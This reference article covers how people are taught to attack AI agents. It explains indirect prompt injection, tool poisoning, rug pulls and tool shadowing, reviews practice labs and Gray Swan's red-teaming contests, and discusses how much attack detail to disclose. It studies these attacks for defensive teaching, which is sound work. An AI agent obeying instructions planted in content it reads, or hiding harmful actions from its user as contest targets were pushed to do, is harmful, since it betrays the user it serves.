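# Teaching people to attack AI agents: courses, practice targets and the debate over disclosure

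## AI agents, how they are hijacked, and what is published about it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending email, browsing the web and making payments. Attackers can hijack an agent by putting instructions in text that it reads. Since this attack was named "prompt injection" in 2022, researchers, companies and teachers have published a great deal about how it works. The material ranges from one-paragraph warnings to games and courses in which anyone can practise the attack on a dummy agent. Developers and attackers can learn about an agent's weaknesses from the same material, so anyone who publishes it has to decide how much to reveal, to whom, and how soon.

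### Agents and their permissions

Researchers have never agreed on where a chatbot ends and an agent begins. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) used four working tests rather than a new definition. A product had to do most of a task on its own, though it could consult its user on critical decisions. It had to pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. It also needed write access to a computer, so that it could change things, and had to handle new and loosely worded tasks. Of the 30 products, twelve were chat applications with tools attached, five worked mainly through a browser or directly on a device, and thirteen were business platforms for automating office work.

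The same survey found little public information about how safe these products are. It found no information for 135 of 240 safety entries, and only four products came with safety evaluations specific to the agent. Outsiders who want to know how agents fail therefore depend heavily on what other outsiders publish.

An agent's permissions are what it may read and do on its user's behalf. On 1 May 2026, six government cyber-security agencies from five countries issued joint guidance on agents (CISA, 2026). The agencies, which include CISA in the United States and ASD's ACSC in Australia, say that an agent's permissions directly determine how much risk it brings. They give two everyday examples of permissions that are too broad: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. They advise never giving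 an agent broad or unrestricted access, and keeping it to low-risk work.

Products do not always follow that advice. Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* notes that in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for its agent Claude Code on three subscription plans. In this mode, the agent stops less often to ask for approval. Connecting agents to more things has also become very easy. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released openly in November 2024, is a common standard for linking agents to outside tools. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025) compares it to USB-C, which replaced many different cables with one. An application's maker sets up an MCP server that offers the application's data and functions, and any agent with an MCP client can then use it. A little over a year after the release, there were 10,000 active servers, according to a post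 on the project's own blog announcing the standard's move to a fund under the Linux Foundation (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

Each server requests its own permissions, which the user can refuse or revoke. But a user who approves them one at a time may grant a combination that nobody has reviewed.

### Why an agent mixes up instructions and text

When an agent works, the software around the model combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the tools have fetched into one long sequence of tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, a 2026 paper on detecting injections, describes an architectural problem: these sources deserve different degrees of trust, but they pass through the same layers of the same network, with no hard boundary between instructions and data. Because the model predicts what comes next from the whole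 sequence, a sentence in a web page that reads like an order may influence the prediction much as a real order would.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C warns against a comparison that programmers tend to make. In SQL injection, an attack nearly thirty years old, someone types a database command into a web form's name field, for example, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. David C rejects the comparison because a language model has no separate channel for outside text. Developers can train a model to rank its owner's instructions above others, or mark outside text as data, and these measures make an attack less likely to work without ruling it out. Poireault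 (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported that the problem was still unsolved in June 2026.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text is in content the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. In David C's example, a recruiter has a model score job applications, and one candidate adds hidden text to a CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate never needs access to the recruiter's system. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the usual case as having three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source the agent consults. The attacker needs to control only part of that source, perhaps one comment under an article. *AgentSys* (2026) points out that the user can trigger the attack just by asking for the page. An attacker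 can plant the same text in many places and wait.

An injection planted on a web page may not work. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages. Around 70% were in parts of the page that a browser does not display. Many were closer to pranks or defences than to theft. The most common kind asked the model for random numbers, and some came from site owners trying to keep AI crawlers off their material. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, the models complied at most 8% of the time, a rate seen in smaller models reading a page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, compliance fell to about 1% or less. However, the search relied on known phrasings, so it would have missed injections in new wording, which a careful attacker has every reason to use.

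### The same page, with and without a mailbox

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page about baking bread. The page's owner has added an instruction, invisible on the screen, for any AI that reads the page to end its summary by praising one brand of flour.

The first assistant has no permissions. It can only receive the text of the page and write an answer. If the hidden line works, the summary ends with an advertisement. That is a nuisance, and the harm could be more serious on a medical page than on this baking page, but it is limited to what the user reads and believes.

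Suppose the same model can also read and send the user's email. The page's owner can change the hidden line to an instruction to send a private message to a stranger. The trick is the same, and the model is no easier to fool than before. The user still gets the summary they asked for and may never find out that the message was sent. Access to the mailbox also creates a second way to attack the agent, because anyone who knows the address can send it text by email.

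OpenAI produced a real example of this while testing the agent in its Atlas browser. An automated attacker that OpenAI had built to look for weaknesses in the agent planted an email in a test inbox. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, the agent was supposed to draft an out-of-office reply but instead sent the chief executive a resignation letter in the user's name.

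Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that the danger of data theft comes from combining three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can influence, and some way to send information out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, "An agent that cannot send email cannot be hijacked into sending email." In practice, it is hard to be sure that every way out is closed, because loading an image from the web or showing the user a link can also send data out. An agent that leaks nothing can still do other harm, such as deleting files or approving a payment.

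Outcomes vary widely even within one test. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US standards institute NIST tried five hijacking tasks, ranging from sending a stranger an innocuous email to copying and deleting the user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt, and 80% when the testers could try 25 times. The model dates from October 2024, so these rates are out of date. It still makes sense to count repeated attempts, because a model's output varies from one run to the next and an attacker who can easily try again will do so.

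### Injections and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way for the user of a model to get output that its safeguards should refuse. People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. Pillar Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, points out that two standard catalogues of attacks on AI, from the security organisations OWASP and MITRE, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The techniques also overlap. Khodayari and colleagues found jailbreak-style language in 43% of the injections they collected.

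In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the victim is usually the agent's user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the one misusing the model. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares injection to phishing. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a long-running series of posts, argued in March 2024 that the stakes therefore differ. He wrote that a jailbreak commonly resulted in an embarrassing screenshot, and that the theoretical worst case was help with a serious crime the user could not have managed alone, while an injection can do as much harm as the application's tools allow. His assessment of jailbreaks has held up less well than his assessment of injections, since models can help with a good deal more now than they could in early 2024.

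The difference between injections and jailbreaks matters a lot when deciding what to publish. People threatened by an injection can protect themselves if they hear about it, by disconnecting the mailbox or no longer letting the agent read messages from strangers. That is a strong reason to tell them, but any reader given a working attack can use it against them the same day. The people a jailbreak puts at risk are mostly outside the conversation and have no setting to change, so a public warning does little for them unless it pushes the developer to act. So an argument for publishing or withholding one kind of attack does not automatically apply to the other.

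### Five levels of detail

Four terms come from the older practice of reporting software flaws. A proof of concept is a working demonstration that somebody can exploit a flaw. Full disclosure means publishing the details to everyone at once, whether or not a fix exists. In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes the details after a fix or an agreed deadline. An embargo is the agreed period during which those who know about a reported flaw keep it private.

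These terms describe when and by what route a flaw becomes public. They are much less specific about how much becomes public, which is often what disputes about teaching attacks are about. The following scale is this reference's own, and no standards body uses it.

1. The class of attack. The joint guidance of the six agencies warns that a malicious email could lead an agent that monitors a mailbox to download malware. A reader learns that this can happen and roughly why.
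2. An account of a real case. The resignation letter is one: it tells what the attacker achieved and through which channel, without the text that did it.
3. A walkthrough on a practice agent, meaning an agent or tool server that somebody has made vulnerable on purpose, with fake data, so that learners can attack it lawfully. A lesson might take a class step by step through misleading an imaginary travel assistant with made-up bookings.
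4. A working attack on a live product. In August 2025 the independent researcher Johann Rehberger published a report a day on flaws in a range of AI tools, a series that Willison, in *Prompt injection*, called "fantastic and horrifying". A report of this sort belongs at level four when it includes a demonstration that readers could repeat.
5. A tool that automates the attack. NIST released its additions to AgentDojo, an open test framework that runs injections against an agent and counts how many succeed.

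The scale measures how much a publication reveals, which is only loosely related to how dangerous it is. AgentDojo is at the highest level, but its bank and travel agency are simulations. A level-four report may describe a vulnerability that the vendor fixed months earlier. The boundaries between levels are also imprecise, since a study of real cases reveals more if it prints the wording of the injections than if it only describes what happened.

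Knowing that a class of attack exists is far from having a version that works, and the difference matters as much to a defender testing a product as to a criminal. In NIST's tests, the strongest attack already in the framework hijacked the agent 11% of the time, while the strongest one that testers then wrote for that particular model succeeded 81% of the time.

If the same lesson serves defenders and attackers, someone has to decide which level should be open to whom, and when. David C puts developer awareness first in a list of precautions and notes that many, but not all, courses on building AI systems cover prompt injection. Few people would object to opening level one to everyone. Disagreement starts at the higher levels, over whether a defender needs to carry out an attack to stop it, how much a published attack adds to what criminals could work out alone, and what an embargo is for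 when the vendor may have no complete fix.

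## Practice agents, courses and attack competitions

To practise hijacking an agent lawfully, a learner needs its owner's permission. Security companies, software firms and individual programmers now publish practice agents, most of them free. Paid courses build lessons around similar targets, and competitions offer cash to anyone who can break agents running on commercial models. Their methods overlap a good deal, but they differ much more in what they leave public, which ranges from worked solutions and automated attack tools to a small sample of attacks that the organisers picked because they fail on closed commercial models.

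### How a practice agent is built

The designer of a practice agent first invents a company or an assistant with a believable job and gives it worthless secrets. For example, one agent in OpenA2A's open-source collection *damn-vulnerable-ai-agent* books flights and holds a make-believe wallet, so an attacker can use a poisoned travel page to steal from it without anyone losing money.

The exercise then needs a goal that software can check. The agent's output is poor evidence that an attack worked, because a language model may falsely report opening a file or make up a plausible password. Some designers therefore plant a specific secret, called a flag, that the learner can get only from the agent. Others check for a change in the simulated environment. In PortSwigger's *Exploiting AI agents to perform destructive actions*, the learner succeeds when another user's account is deleted.

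Some designers raise the difficulty by adding defences. In PentesterLab's *AI Security*, a course of short exercises, the easiest chatbot has no defences, later ones refuse to reveal their secret, and harder ones have filters on their input or output. Other designers add capabilities to the agent, each of which gives the attacker another way to attack it.

A practice agent can put the learner's computer at risk even if its data is fake. If the agent has a flaw that lets an attacker run code, the code runs on whatever machine hosts the agent, which may well be the learner's laptop. Some makers avoid this by hosting the agent themselves. Others tell learners to run it in a container or a virtual machine, which is a sealed-off computer within the computer. The security-testing company Appsecco gives the strictest advice. Learners should use a disposable machine on an isolated network and distrust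 everything the tools return, according to SourcePulse's summary of Appsecco's project, *vulnerable-mcp-servers-lab*.

Teachers of web security worked out most of this long before there were AI agents to attack. WebGoat, from OWASP, pairs lessons with exercises on a deliberately insecure website. Damn Vulnerable Web Application (DVWA) lets learners switch the same page between several levels of protection, the last of which shows secure code. Juice Shop, another OWASP project, is a fictional online shop with a scoreboard that records each successful attack. Makers of practice agents openly borrow from these projects. Two current projects reuse the words "damn vulnerable", and OpenA2A bills its own as "The DVWA of AI agents".

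The web designs do not carry over perfectly to language models, because a flawed web page usually responds to the same input in the same way and a language model may not. PortSwigger warns learners that its lab uses a live model and that they may have to rephrase an attack or run it again. A sound attack can therefore fail by chance. OpenA2A supplies a simulated model that needs no outside service, which removes much of this uncertainty, but the simulation behaves more like a script than a live model does.

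### GitHub's ProdBot

The code-hosting company GitHub has run the Secure Code Game, a free training game, since March 2023. GitHub's *Hack the AI agent* introduces the game's fourth season, which is about agents. The target is ProdBot, a fictional productivity assistant that works from the command line and turns ordinary sentences into computer commands. GitHub modelled it on real products, including the personal assistant OpenClaw and its own Copilot CLI. At every level the player tries to get ProdBot to reveal the contents of a file that it should never show anyone, but how much ProdBot can do varies between levels.

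1. Commands. ProdBot writes and runs commands inside a sandbox, a workspace meant to keep it away from the rest of the machine.
2. The web. ProdBot can browse a simulated internet of news, finance, sports and shopping sites, so it now reads text that its user did not write.
3. Outside tools. It connects to MCP servers for stock quotes, web browsing and cloud backup.
4. Skills and memory. It runs ready-made plug-ins that its fictional organisation has approved, and it remembers the user's preferences from one session to the next.
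5. Other agents. Six specialised agents work together, with three MCP servers, three skills and a simulated web of open-source projects. The fictional platform comes with a promise that every agent is sandboxed and all the data verified, which the player has to test.

GitHub chose this order to match how real assistants develop. The order also suits teaching because it separates risks that arrive all at once in a finished product. A player learns the sandbox before dealing with indirect injection. Level four adds the agent's memory and things the organisation has approved, both of which people tend to trust.

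Players need no experience of AI or programming, because they type everything in plain language. GitHub estimates that the whole season takes about two hours and that getting started takes under two minutes. The game runs in the browser on Codespaces, GitHub's online programming environment, which is free for up to 60 hours a month. Players can skip to any level. Joseph Katsioloudes, who created the game, argues that security teams already face the attack patterns it uses. He cites a flaw in the OpenClaw assistant through which a malicious link could steal a user's login token and give an attacker full control.

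GitHub's *A free hands-on course on AI security*, which announced Season 3, describes six challenges that require players to defend as well as attack. In each, the player first gets a chatbot to reveal a hidden secret, then rewrites the code and the chatbot's instructions so that the same prompts stop working while the application still does its job. Players learn to filter what users type, check the model's output before anyone sees it, and have the model check its own answers. GitHub's announcement of Season 4 describes five levels of attack and no repair. One possible explanation is that ProdBot leaves players less to repair, because the surest way to protect it would often be to remove the capability that the level has just introduced, which would make the game dull.

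The number of people who have played the agent season is unclear. The home page of GitHub Security Lab's *Secure Code Game* and the Season 4 announcement both give a figure of more than 10,000 players. But GitHub had already published that figure when it launched Season 3, so it cannot be a count of Season 4 players.

Players who get stuck can look up the answers in the project's solution files, according to Adversa AI, a security company that wrote about playing through the game. GitHub's announcement doesn't name the vulnerability at each level, to avoid spoiling the fun.

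### Other free labs

PortSwigger, which makes software for testing websites, chose a security tool as its practice target. Its *AI-powered scanner vulnerabilities* explains that security teams now use agents to look for flaws in their own websites. Such a scanner logs in as a user, reads comments and product reviews, and decides what to test next. An attacker who can post a comment can therefore plant instructions for an agent that has access the attacker lacks.

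In one lab the learner makes the scanner delete an account. In PortSwigger's *Exploiting AI agents to exfiltrate sensitive information* the learner makes it leak private data, and *Exploiting AI agents to trigger secondary vulnerabilities* combines the injection with an ordinary web flaw that lets requests reach internal systems. In a fourth lab the scanner has defences. The accompanying lesson gives advice on making an injection convincing. For defence, it recommends giving the scanner only the permissions a test needs, keeping its account separate from any administrator's, and enforcing access rules on the server instead of trusting the model to refuse. The labs do not require learners to apply these defences.

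Two of the projects deal with MCP. One, Santhanalakshmi Ganesan's *Damn Vulnerable MCP Server*, has ten challenges (three easy, four medium and three hard). Some teach attacks that barely existed before agents. In tool poisoning, the attacker hides instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads when deciding how to use the tool. In a rug pull, a tool changes its behaviour after the user has installed it. In tool shadowing, a malicious tool uses a name clash to take the place of a legitimate one. Ganesan built the project with AI coding tools and provides solution guides, but asks users to try each challenge before reading them.

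Appsecco's labs are a set of separate vulnerable servers, apparently nine, according to *Vulnerable MCP Labs, Pathfinding.cloud, Prompt Injection Taxonomy*, an issue of the security newsletter tl;dr sec. They cover indirect prompt injection and several decades-old faults, such as reading files outside a permitted folder, running untrusted text as code, relying on outdated packages and leaving passwords exposed. Unlike prompt injection, these older faults have well-understood fixes, so they would suit a repair exercise. ReversingLabs, a software-security company, collected comments on the labs from outside specialists. Vijay Sarvepalli of the CERT division at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute valued them because they make weaknesses "explicit, tangible, and reproducible". His comment is an experienced person's opinion of the design, and the article includes no measurements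 of what learners gained.

The broadest free project is OpenA2A's, with 22 challenges at four levels of difficulty and twelve categories of attack. It has agents vulnerable to poisoned documents, agents whose memory an attacker can corrupt, and agents that trust other agents too readily. It also has a hardened agent, SecureBot, so a learner can send the same attack to it and to a weak agent and compare the results. Other agents come in pairs with identical code, one of which runs under OpenA2A's own access control product, AIM. When both receive the same injection, both attempt the forbidden action, but AIM blocks the protected agent's attempt. OpenA2A cautions in its instructions that this doesn't show AIM makes the agent secure, because AIM stopped one particular outgoing action and the protected agent can still leak data in the text of a chat.

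OpenA2A includes an attack tool, HackMyAgent, that runs a series of attacks automatically. The tool can also scan a flawed set-up, repair it itself and scan again. The package registry npm recorded 21 downloads of the project a week, which leaves out people who install it by other means.

*Chatbot Agent Exploit Labs*, from the security research company Trail of Bits, is smaller and closer to an ordinary office. It provides a tool-using chatbot and four labs. Learners first explore the chatbot with its guardrails (input and output filters) switched on and off. They then make it open an internal page, reveal its developer's instructions, and hand over another employee's data. They must complete the internal page and employee data tasks twice, once by typing to the chatbot and once through text it reads from elsewhere, which makes the difference between direct and indirect injection unusually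 clear.

| Labs | Attack classes | Safety warning | Must the learner fix the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortSwigger | Indirect injection leading to deletion, data theft and access to internal systems | PortSwigger hosts the labs and notifies learners that it logs their exchanges with the AI | No; the lesson explains defences |
| *Damn Vulnerable MCP Server* | Direct and indirect injection, poisoned and shadowed tools, rug pulls, excessive permissions, stolen tokens, code execution | For education only; never reproduce the flaws in a live system | No |
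| OpenA2A | Twelve categories, including injection, jailbreaks, memory, supply chain and attacks between agents | Never expose it to the internet; get permission before testing other people's systems | No; automatic repair is available |
| Appsecco's labs, in SourcePulse's summary | Indirect injection, file access, code execution, look-alike names, outdated packages, leaked secrets | Disposable machine on an isolated network | No repair task described |
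| Trail of Bits | Direct and indirect injection, extraction of hidden instructions, access to another user's data | None in the project's instructions | No; learners can adjust the filters |

Most of the warnings protect the learner's own computer or remind the learner of the law, but they do nothing to stop someone who has finished the exercises from trying the same attacks elsewhere. Surprisingly, the last column shows that none of these five projects requires a repair, although GitHub's earlier seasons show that a game can require one. Leaving out repairs may make learners worse defenders even if they enjoy the game.

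### Paid courses

Paid courses are not necessarily more advanced than the free labs. PentesterLab, which sells practical training in security testing, lists 58 exercises in its AI course. Only seven were open when it published its completion figures, and all seven are about getting a secret out of a chatbot. Every exercise on agents and MCP was labelled "coming soon". The easiest exercise, asking a model with no defences for its secret, had been completed by 161 students. Only 32 had got past the filter that blocks any answer containing the secret. These numbers are much smaller than GitHub's 10,000, but they count people who finished a specific AI exercise.

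PentesterLab publishes a free, short description of each exercise, covering the type of flaw it contains and roughly what the student has to do about it. Students pay to try the exercise themselves. The page lists no price for the course.

TCM Security is more open about its prices. Its six-hour beginners' course, *AI Hacking 101*, is included in a membership that starts at $29.99 a month and covers the company's whole catalogue. Students need a reasonably powerful computer. TCM suggests some knowledge of security testing and a free four-hour introduction to AI, but requires neither. Students attack a custom-built chatbot connected to a fictional company's documents. Most lessons deal with extracting information or producing harmful text, and only one, on abusing a support-ticket workflow, directly covers what a model can do through its tools. An early lesson covers ethical hacking, and students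 are expected to be able to recommend remedies by the end. They can then take a separate exam for a certificate.

SANS, a well-known provider of professional security training, hosted an evening talk called *Prompt Injection in Agentic AI* (2026) at an event in September 2026. The talk was advertised as explaining how untrusted instructions get into an agent through outside content, tools and memory, and how the damage spreads when several agents work together. It ends with defences. The speaker, Viswanath Chirravuri, is also involved in two SANS courses, SEC545 and SEC546. A talk like this has no practice agent, so the audience learns what to look out for without having to make an attack work.

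### The Gray Swan challenge

Competitions are meant to find attacks that nobody has listed yet, whereas every exercise in a course has a known answer. NIST argues for competitions on this basis, and its own tests of newly written attacks support the argument.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems and sells protection for them, ran its Agent Red Teaming Challenge from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's agreement to find weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was the main sponsor, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers also contributed. According to Gray Swan (2025), 161 people shared $171,800 in prizes, and the top ten contestants won fast-tracked job interviews at the company and the institute.

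*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper from Gray Swan and the UK institute, describes the design. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools, rules for the agent to follow and a definition of what counted as breaking them. One agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and contestants, logged in as one patient, had to obtain another patient's records. Another agent sold insulin, and contestants had to get it to charge ten times the legal maximum. The agents ran on 22 models, which had code names so that contestants didn't know whose product they were attacking. New scenarios appeared each week in four waves. Automated judges gave a first verdict, and staff at the UK institute handled appeals.

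Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded, or roughly one in 29. Contestants broke every model on every type of behaviour tested. Five of them tied at 924 different breaks, which suggests that they had run out of things to break, and Gray Swan separated them by speed.

The total includes two different kinds of attack. The paper describes all 1.8 million attempts as prompt injections, but in many of them the contestant was the agent's own user and typed straight to it, which is closer to jailbreaking. Attacks hidden in outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct chat. Both rates are averages, calculated in a way that gives higher figures than dividing all successes by all attempts. The models in the contest are long out of date, so the rates reveal little about current products. The gap between the two rates is more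 interesting, because a stranger who can't chat with the agent directly can still hide an attack in the data it reads.

In Gray Swan's next large contest, contestants could not chat with the agents directly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Contestants had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, give the user a final message that showed no sign of it. They succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

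Contestants could read the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that a real attacker would usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit for this kind of one-shot attack, not as an estimate of how often agents are compromised in everyday use.

### What happened to the winning attacks

A contest of this size produces many working attacks, and the organisers have to decide who gets them. After the 2025 challenge, the sponsoring laboratories received the full set to test their next models with. Gray Swan also withheld the names of seven models at their developers' request, so those models are anonymous in the public ranking.

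The paper on that challenge presents a benchmark, a standard test that others could run, built from 4,700 of the successful attacks. The researchers planned to publish the test cases but keep the leaderboard private, to prevent misuse and to stop developers from training their models to resist only the attacks on the list. The paper still lists the most common strategies, with a shortened example of each that had worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models in the contest.

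For the later contest, the organisers set more precise rules about who received what. They published the full test environment without the attacks, so that anyone can try their own. They also published 95 attacks that had succeeded against Qwen, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba, after checking that none worked on any of the closed commercial models. Each participating laboratory received the attacks on its own models and on the openly downloadable ones. Only the British and American government institutes received everything.

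The public therefore has about 1% of the successful attacks. A developer outside the group can ask Gray Swan to test a model against a larger selection of 2,679 attacks, but will see only the score. This looks like a reasonable compromise, although the companies that sponsor contests can learn more about their models' weaknesses than a small firm building an agent on those models can. Researchers who publish papers face similar choices about what to release, but they usually have no sponsors to share the rest with.

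Contests have since become routine. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI developer Reflection published in November, lists six rounds of the indirect-injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported a redesigned platform in October with $300,000 in prizes. Gray Swan's *Latest News* presents the redesign as a way to open the work to people of all backgrounds. A rival event from CrowdStrike, another security company, was *Agents of Chaos*, which offered $100,000 for a three-act game that opened on 31 August.

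Attack competitions have also become a route into paid work. Gray Swan (2025) announced weekly practice challenges that June and said it had already hired more than ten contractors from among its contestants and paid out over $370,000. Contestants are partly students, partly job applicants and, since most win nothing, partly unpaid testers.

The newest format, described in the Reflection report, is a three-week public bug bounty on indirect injection against "production agent harnesses", meaning the software that surrounds a model in a product people use. Earlier contests used real models in simulated surroundings. A successful bounty entry is an attack on a working product, so publishing it before the developer has had time to respond would be much riskier.

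### Where the offerings fall on the five levels

Most of this material belongs at level three, a walkthrough on a practice agent. This applies to GitHub's game, PortSwigger's labs, *Damn Vulnerable MCP Server*, Appsecco's servers, Trail of Bits' labs and the practical parts of the PentesterLab and TCM courses. Some provide more of the solution than others. GitHub's solution files are public, and PortSwigger has published a worked attack for its data-theft lab, but it released its labs on deleting an account and reaching internal systems with only a promise of solutions to come. PentesterLab's free exercise descriptions are at level one. The SANS talk is mostly at level one but reaches level two where it uses real cases.

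OpenA2A's project covers levels three and five because it supplies practice agents and a tool that attacks them automatically. Gray Swan's published test environment is also at level five, but it doesn't include the attacks that would make it dangerous. The 95 Qwen attacks fall between levels three and four because they work on a real model inside a simulated agent. The examples printed in the 2025 paper also fall between those levels. Successful entries in the new bug bounty would be at level four if anyone published them.

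Levels three and four are less separate for agents than they were for websites. A learner who breaks into Juice Shop must find a similar mistake in somebody else's code before they can use the skill elsewhere. But a practice agent may run on the same commercial model as a real product, with only the company and the secrets made up. GitHub's game uses models from GitHub's general catalogue, and in Season 3 GitHub deliberately left their normal safeguards on for realism. Wording that works on such a model in a game might also work on it elsewhere. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives some grounds for concern. It found that attacks that beat the more resistant models tended to work on weaker ones, and that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. It also found that most attacks were specific to one model and task, though a significant minority worked widely after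 small changes.

How much a walkthrough reveals therefore depends partly on the model its target runs on. Trail of Bits uses small, openly available models that run on the learner's own computer, and OpenA2A uses a simulated model that no product uses. Exercises like these can teach a class of attack while revealing little about how to beat a current commercial agent, but their targets are also less like the agents that defenders will have to protect.

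## Does teaching attack produce better defenders?

People who build practice agents assume that carrying out attacks makes a person better at preventing them. Computer security teachers assumed the same about viruses and break-ins long before AI agents existed, and their critics asked for proof. One of the few controlled trials, at a German university in 2007, found no clear difference between students who had practised attack more and those who had practised defence more.

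### Calgary's virus laboratory

In May 2003 the University of Calgary announced that fourth-year computer science students would learn about viruses by writing them. Fisher (2003), in *University of Calgary to Offer Virus-Writing Class*, thought it might be the first such class anywhere. Some American and European universities already taught about malicious software, or malware, but ITBusiness.ca reported that Calgary's students would have to create it. The course also covered countermeasures, law and ethics. John Aycock, who taught it, believed that a professional who wants to stop viruses should be able to write one. Virus Bulletin, the antivirus industry's magazine, disagreed and called the plan "barking up the very wrong tree" in *School without thought* (2003).

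Antivirus companies objected to the University of Calgary's virus-writing course, arguing that nobody needs to write a new virus to learn how to stop one, since about 80,000 already existed. Graham Cluley of the antivirus company Sophos called the course "an appalling idea" in Times Higher Education's *PC virus course is 'likely to backfire'* (2003). Some companies said they would not hire anyone who had taken it, according to the news digest *Univ. of Calgary Defends Decision to Offer Virus-Writing Course* (2003).

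Supporters had no proof either. A sceptic on a mailing list asked one supporter, Jarvis, to explain why a student who had never written malware would be less able to deal with new threats. Jarvis (2003) replied, "Obviously I can't prove that," but thought Aycock's graduates would still have one extra tool.

The university kept the course and built a strict laboratory for it. Aycock and Barker (2004), in *Creating a Secure Computer Virus Laboratory*, point out that no technical barrier can stop a student from doing the work somewhere else, so many of their safeguards dealt with people. Before entering the lab, students spent roughly the first tenth of the course on law and another tenth on ethics. They had to sign an agreement written by the university's lawyers, and anyone who refused could transfer to another course without penalty. They worked in pairs, and a machine would start only when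 both partners had logged in, so one student could not misuse it alone.

The lab was a locked room with no network connection and two cameras. Phones and disks had to stay behind a line of tape on the floor, and Aycock made a point of leaving his own phone there. At the end of the course, staff wiped the hard drives and cleared the printer's memory. Aycock and Barker report no security problems while the lab was running. They also acknowledge that they had no reliable way to reach the right people at antivirus companies quickly if something escaped, and that nobody had measured whether the legal, ethical and social safeguards worked.

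In 2005 Calgary added spam and spyware to its teaching, as Virus Bulletin's *University of Calgary teaches spam* (2005) reported. This time at least one industry executive was supportive. The chief executive of SurfControl, an anti-spam company, said he would rather hire engineers who already knew how spam and spyware worked, according to EDUCAUSE's *University Offers Spam and Spyware Writing Course*. His company wasn't one of the antivirus companies that had objected in 2003, so his comment doesn't show that any of them had changed their minds.

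### Sonoma State and the courses that followed

George Ledin of Sonoma State University in California wanted all computer science students to study malware and write their own. In an essay that Schneier quotes in *Teaching Viruses and Worms*, Ledin compared writing malware to field training for police officers and clinical experience for surgeons. After Ledin first taught the course, Schneier noted that no student had written a virus for a class project and no new malware had escaped.

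Later students did write code that could do damage. Bohemian's *Virtual Virtues* (2008) describes a student demonstrating a few lines of code that could cripple a computer within minutes, even one protected by popular antivirus software. Getting past such software was a focus of the course, and Virus Bulletin's *Malware writing teacher revives old rows* (2008) reports that Ledin meant this as a criticism of the companies that sold it.

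*College class teaches virus-writing*, a copy of Newsweek's article on the course, reports that critics compared Ledin to A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology to North Korea, and that managers at some security companies vowed not to hire his students. "The virus writers don't need me," Ledin told Patrizio (2008) in *Malware How-to's Part of Computer Science Class*. That is a reasonable answer to the fear that he was training criminals, but it doesn't address the other complaint in the same article, that writing a virus teaches students little about security.

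Ledin was still teaching security and malware in spring 2018, according to Sonoma State University's *Professor George Ledin*, and his reading list included Aycock's textbook. By then many universities and colleges taught ethical hacking, or attacking systems with their owners' permission. Some had begun before Calgary. The Technical University of Darmstadt held its first practical course with attack exercises in 1999, according to *Vergleich von Lehransätzen für die Ausbildung in IT-Sicherheit* (Mink, 2009), a German doctoral thesis comparing ways of teaching security. Sam Bowne started a class called "Ethical Hacking and Network Defense" at the City College of San Francisco (The Register, 2007). At Merrimack College in Massachusetts, students learned to break into computers and telephone systems and practised on one another in a lab (Schaffhauser, 2009, *IT Course at Merrimack Teaches Students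 How To Hack*).

Some of these courses produce work that defenders can use directly. Students at Darmstadt look for unknown flaws in open-source software as part of their grade. In one semester, 29 students found 14 flaws, one of which received an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, according to usd's *14 Vulnerabilities. 1 CVE. Countless Practical Insights* (2024). The company usd helps teach the course, so it has an interest in presenting it well, but these findings are more concrete evidence than praise from students.

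### Arguments for and against

The main argument for attack exercises is that defenders must recognise how systems fail. Dornseif, Gärtner and colleagues (2005), in *An Offensive Approach to Teaching Information Security*, complained that university courses were often too theoretical or out of date, and wanted students to experience failures for themselves. Mink adds that teaching attack is more motivating, because finding one hole proves a system insecure, whereas no exercise can prove it secure. He also notes that cryptographers produced very good ciphers only after researchers began attacking ciphers in public, and that carmakers improve safety by crashing cars.

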